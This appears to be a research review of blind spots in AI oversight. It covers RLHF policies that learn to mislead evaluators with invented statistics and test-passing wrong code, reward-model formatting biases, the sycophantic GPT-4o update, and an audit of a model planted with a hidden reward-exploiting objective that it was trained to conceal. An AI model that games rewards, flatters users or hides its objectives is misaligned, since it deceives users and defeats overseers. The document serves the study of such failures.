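Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people approve more of a model's wrong outputs after the model has had this type of training. They chose two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a language model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the right answers. In the second, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

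Wen and colleagues trained the policies on signals that were easier to obtain than human evaluators' verdicts. For the passages, they used two reward models in separate runs, one fitted to human judgements of this task and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the policy when its program passed the two simplest tests. This rule imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

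Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs produced before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Time limit | Change in approval (percentage points) | False positives before training | False positives after training |
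|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 3 minutes | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 3 minutes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 10 minutes | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A false positive here is a wrong output that an evaluator judged correct. Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. With the reward model for this task, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

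The change came from the outputs, not from careless evaluators. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The starting model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, while the trained policy argued consistently and invented more convincing statistics. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one printed example, its program fooled the evaluators even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% and didn't fool them.

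### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. The training program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound right. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

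Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model, but gave the full passages to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and made the prompts more realistic. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, and the new model or prompts explain some of it.

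This partial replication covered one of the three runs and did not include human evaluators. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found milder faults, including descriptions cut short in roughly a third of the problems, but did not retrain the policy.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the reward models' information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That fairly describes rushed evaluators, but the original paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention the missing passages. The experiment is still good evidence that a policy trained on a signal that favours plausibility can lead people to accept more wrong answers, even when they have the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that risk. But the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect, and the increases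 in the table are probably too large.

A separate experiment is consistent with the human study but does not replicate it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, all four types of misleading language that the researchers measured also became more common. On politically sensitive questions, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

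### Formatting that people and models both like

Some preferences that the overseer and the system share are about appearance rather than truth. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the formatting of preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. It then tested models on 200 pairs of responses per formatting feature, with each pair differing only in that feature. The first two columns of figures below give the share of preferred and rejected responses that contain each feature. The last two show how often a model favoured the response with the feature, where 50% would mean no bias.

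| Feature | People's choices in Chatbot Arena | GPT-4's choices in AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo, matched pairs | FsfairX reward model, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% preferred, 4.5% rejected | 42.8% preferred, 16.8% rejected | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% preferred, 31.7% rejected | 61.7% preferred, 50.0% rejected | 75.8% | 68.5% |
| Emojis | 0.7% preferred, 0.6% rejected | 2.0% preferred, 1.4% rejected | 86.8% | 15.0% |
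| Links | 1.2% preferred, 1.1% rejected | 1.6% preferred, 1.3% rejected | 87.3% | 64.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people, GPT-4 and many reward models all favour bold text and lists, but that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. In the Chatbot Arena data, people's choices also lean towards emojis and links, but only very slightly.

A tester who uses GPT-4 as the overseer would accept a reward model's bonus for links, but a human overseer might correct it. A human overseer would help much less with a bonus for bold text, because people also tend to choose responses with bold text.

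The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about models, because people did not judge the matched pairs. They may seem to prefer lists only because better answers contain more of them. They may also have good reasons to like lists, which can make an answer easier to read. But even a reasonable preference can cause problems in training, since adding a list is easier than improving the content. Very little data is enough to teach a reward model a preference for formatting. When Zhang and colleagues added enough pairs favouring bold text to make up 0.7% of the training set, a reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%.

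### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how the update passed its tests.

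The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish figures for how much each change contributed.

Before release, the offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, were generally positive. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's written rules for its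 models discouraged it.

OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and released the new version between Thursday, 24 April, and the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good
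- give more weight to hands-on testing
- consider an early trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback
- broaden its offline evaluations and improve its A/B tests.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither post reports how well the promised changes worked.

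Users preferred behaviour that went against OpenAI's own rules, and the reward signal rewarded it. The missing test could have caught the problem because it would have checked the model against those rules instead of users' immediate reactions. Chandna and colleagues point out that users' ratings differ from the judgements of paid annotators, so the episode is weaker evidence about training that relies only on annotators.

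### Slower and better-informed overseers

One way to look for errors that the overseer shares with the system is to give a sample of outputs to people with more time or knowledge. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from people who worked without a time limit, so slower judgement evidently resolved many questions that people could not resolve in three minutes.

The sample given to the slower overseer has to include outputs that the first overseer accepted. In the example at the start of this section, reviewing the 70 rejected outputs again would reveal none of the 30 bad outputs among the 930 accepted ones. A random sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about three bad ones on average, with about a 3% chance of containing none. If the slower overseer recognises them as bad, the tester learns that the first overseer has a blind spot, although finding all 30 would take many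 more reviews.

Adding more overseers of the same type is a poor substitute. Afrin and Shihab use a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

where $J$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a huge panel is worth no more than two.

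Agreement among judges should therefore not always settle a label. *JABER* (2026), a method for deciding how to check existing labels, allows for the possibility that judges agree because they share a bias, not because the label is right. For example, suppose a label has a 20% chance of being wrong, and each judge endorses 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. One endorsement lowers the chance of error to 7.7%, and a second, independent endorsement lowers it to 2.7%. If the second judge always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance of error stays at 7.7%.

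Slow review mainly helps with errors that come from haste or ignorance. People with unlimited time may still prefer answers that agree with them or use bold text. In the GPT-4o case, the experts' advantage probably came from their familiarity with how the model should behave. Expert time is also expensive, so most outputs would still get only a quick judgment.

### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check the answer, the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's impression of it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded policies for correctness instead of the more easily obtained signals, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A reward based on a proof checker or a full set of tests favours bad answers only if somebody has specified the check badly, whereas a reward fitted to people's preferences can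 favour them even when every step works as intended.

But an automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. The reward for passing two simple tests was also automatic, and the policy learned to write wrong programs that passed them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that rejecting good answers in automatic checks tends to slow learning, while accepting bad ones in a pattern that a policy can exploit may stall or ruin it.

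Programs can't check the answers to much of what people ask a chatbot, including most requests for advice and anything that depends on tone. The GPT-4o update went wrong in these areas. A program that checks only the final answer will also pass a correct answer that comes with a misleading explanation.

### Help for the overseer

Researchers have also tried to help overseers judge outputs they can't judge alone. A language model can write a critique, generate test cases, split a task into smaller parts, or argue against another model while a person decides between them. In the programming experiment, better test cases would have addressed the evaluators' main weakness. A program that compares quotations with the passage would catch invented quotations, though not selective ones.

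According to Wen and colleagues, most research on such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to detect wrong outputs automatically. Nearly the same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the policies from Wen and colleagues' experiment.

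People may also trust an AI system's help too much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected labels suggested by an AI showed a weak tendency to save work by reporting too few errors. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

The helper may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. Choosing a helper from another developer should reduce the overlap, but choosing a more capable one may increase it. Assistance is therefore most useful when it produces something the person can verify, such as a failing test, rather than just another opinion.

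### Auditing a model with planted flaws

An overseer who sees only outputs can miss a problem that is visible in a model's training data or internal activity. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025 by planting a flaw in a model and asking other researchers to find it.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and papers that described these biases as real discoveries. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five too, although it had never received a reward for doing so. It also exploited new biases that it read about in a prompt. They concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever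 it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the flaw. The first three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 described the invented biases. The fourth could only send prompts to the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of the model's odd behaviour and identify more than 90% of the biases.

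| Team | What it had | How it found the invented documents | Hours of work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Inspected internal features that were active on a prompt about concerning behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Catalogued odd behaviours, then found a related internal feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no tool for finding internal features | Wrote the start of the model's replies to draw out clues, and searched the data for names and keywords | 6 | 10 |
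| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. Once a team had found the documents, listing the biases was easy. The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the model's exploitative behaviours and never found their cause, even though Marks tried to help by pointing out one behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself.

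Access to the data made a large difference here, but the test may have been unusually easy for teams that had it, because the training documents described each bias in plain words. If a bias comes only from labelers' tendency to prefer confident answers, no document in the training data will describe it. The hours are also a poor guide to which technique is best, since there were only four teams and they differed in size and experience.

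In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Simple prompting methods again failed to expose its objective, including two that had sometimes worked on the original. One internal feature became active when the model exploited many different biases, but the researchers ran no contest between human teams, so they couldn't tell whether an auditor would have noticed it.

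The planted biases also differ from shared errors. An auditor who saw irrelevant chocolate in a recipe would probably find it strange, so the audit tested whether people could trace strange behaviour to its cause, not whether they would recognise a fault that they found attractive.

Testers can measure how often an overseer accepts wrong answers by planting convincing ones among the outputs it reviews. If the overseer accepts 15 of 50, the estimated false positive rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The developer can use this rate to estimate roughly how many bad outputs a probe could have missed when it finds none, but only if the policy's errors are no more convincing than the planted ones. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training the policy raised the false positive rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, so a tester would need to draw new planted answers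 from the trained policy and use a slower overseer or an exact check to confirm that they are wrong.
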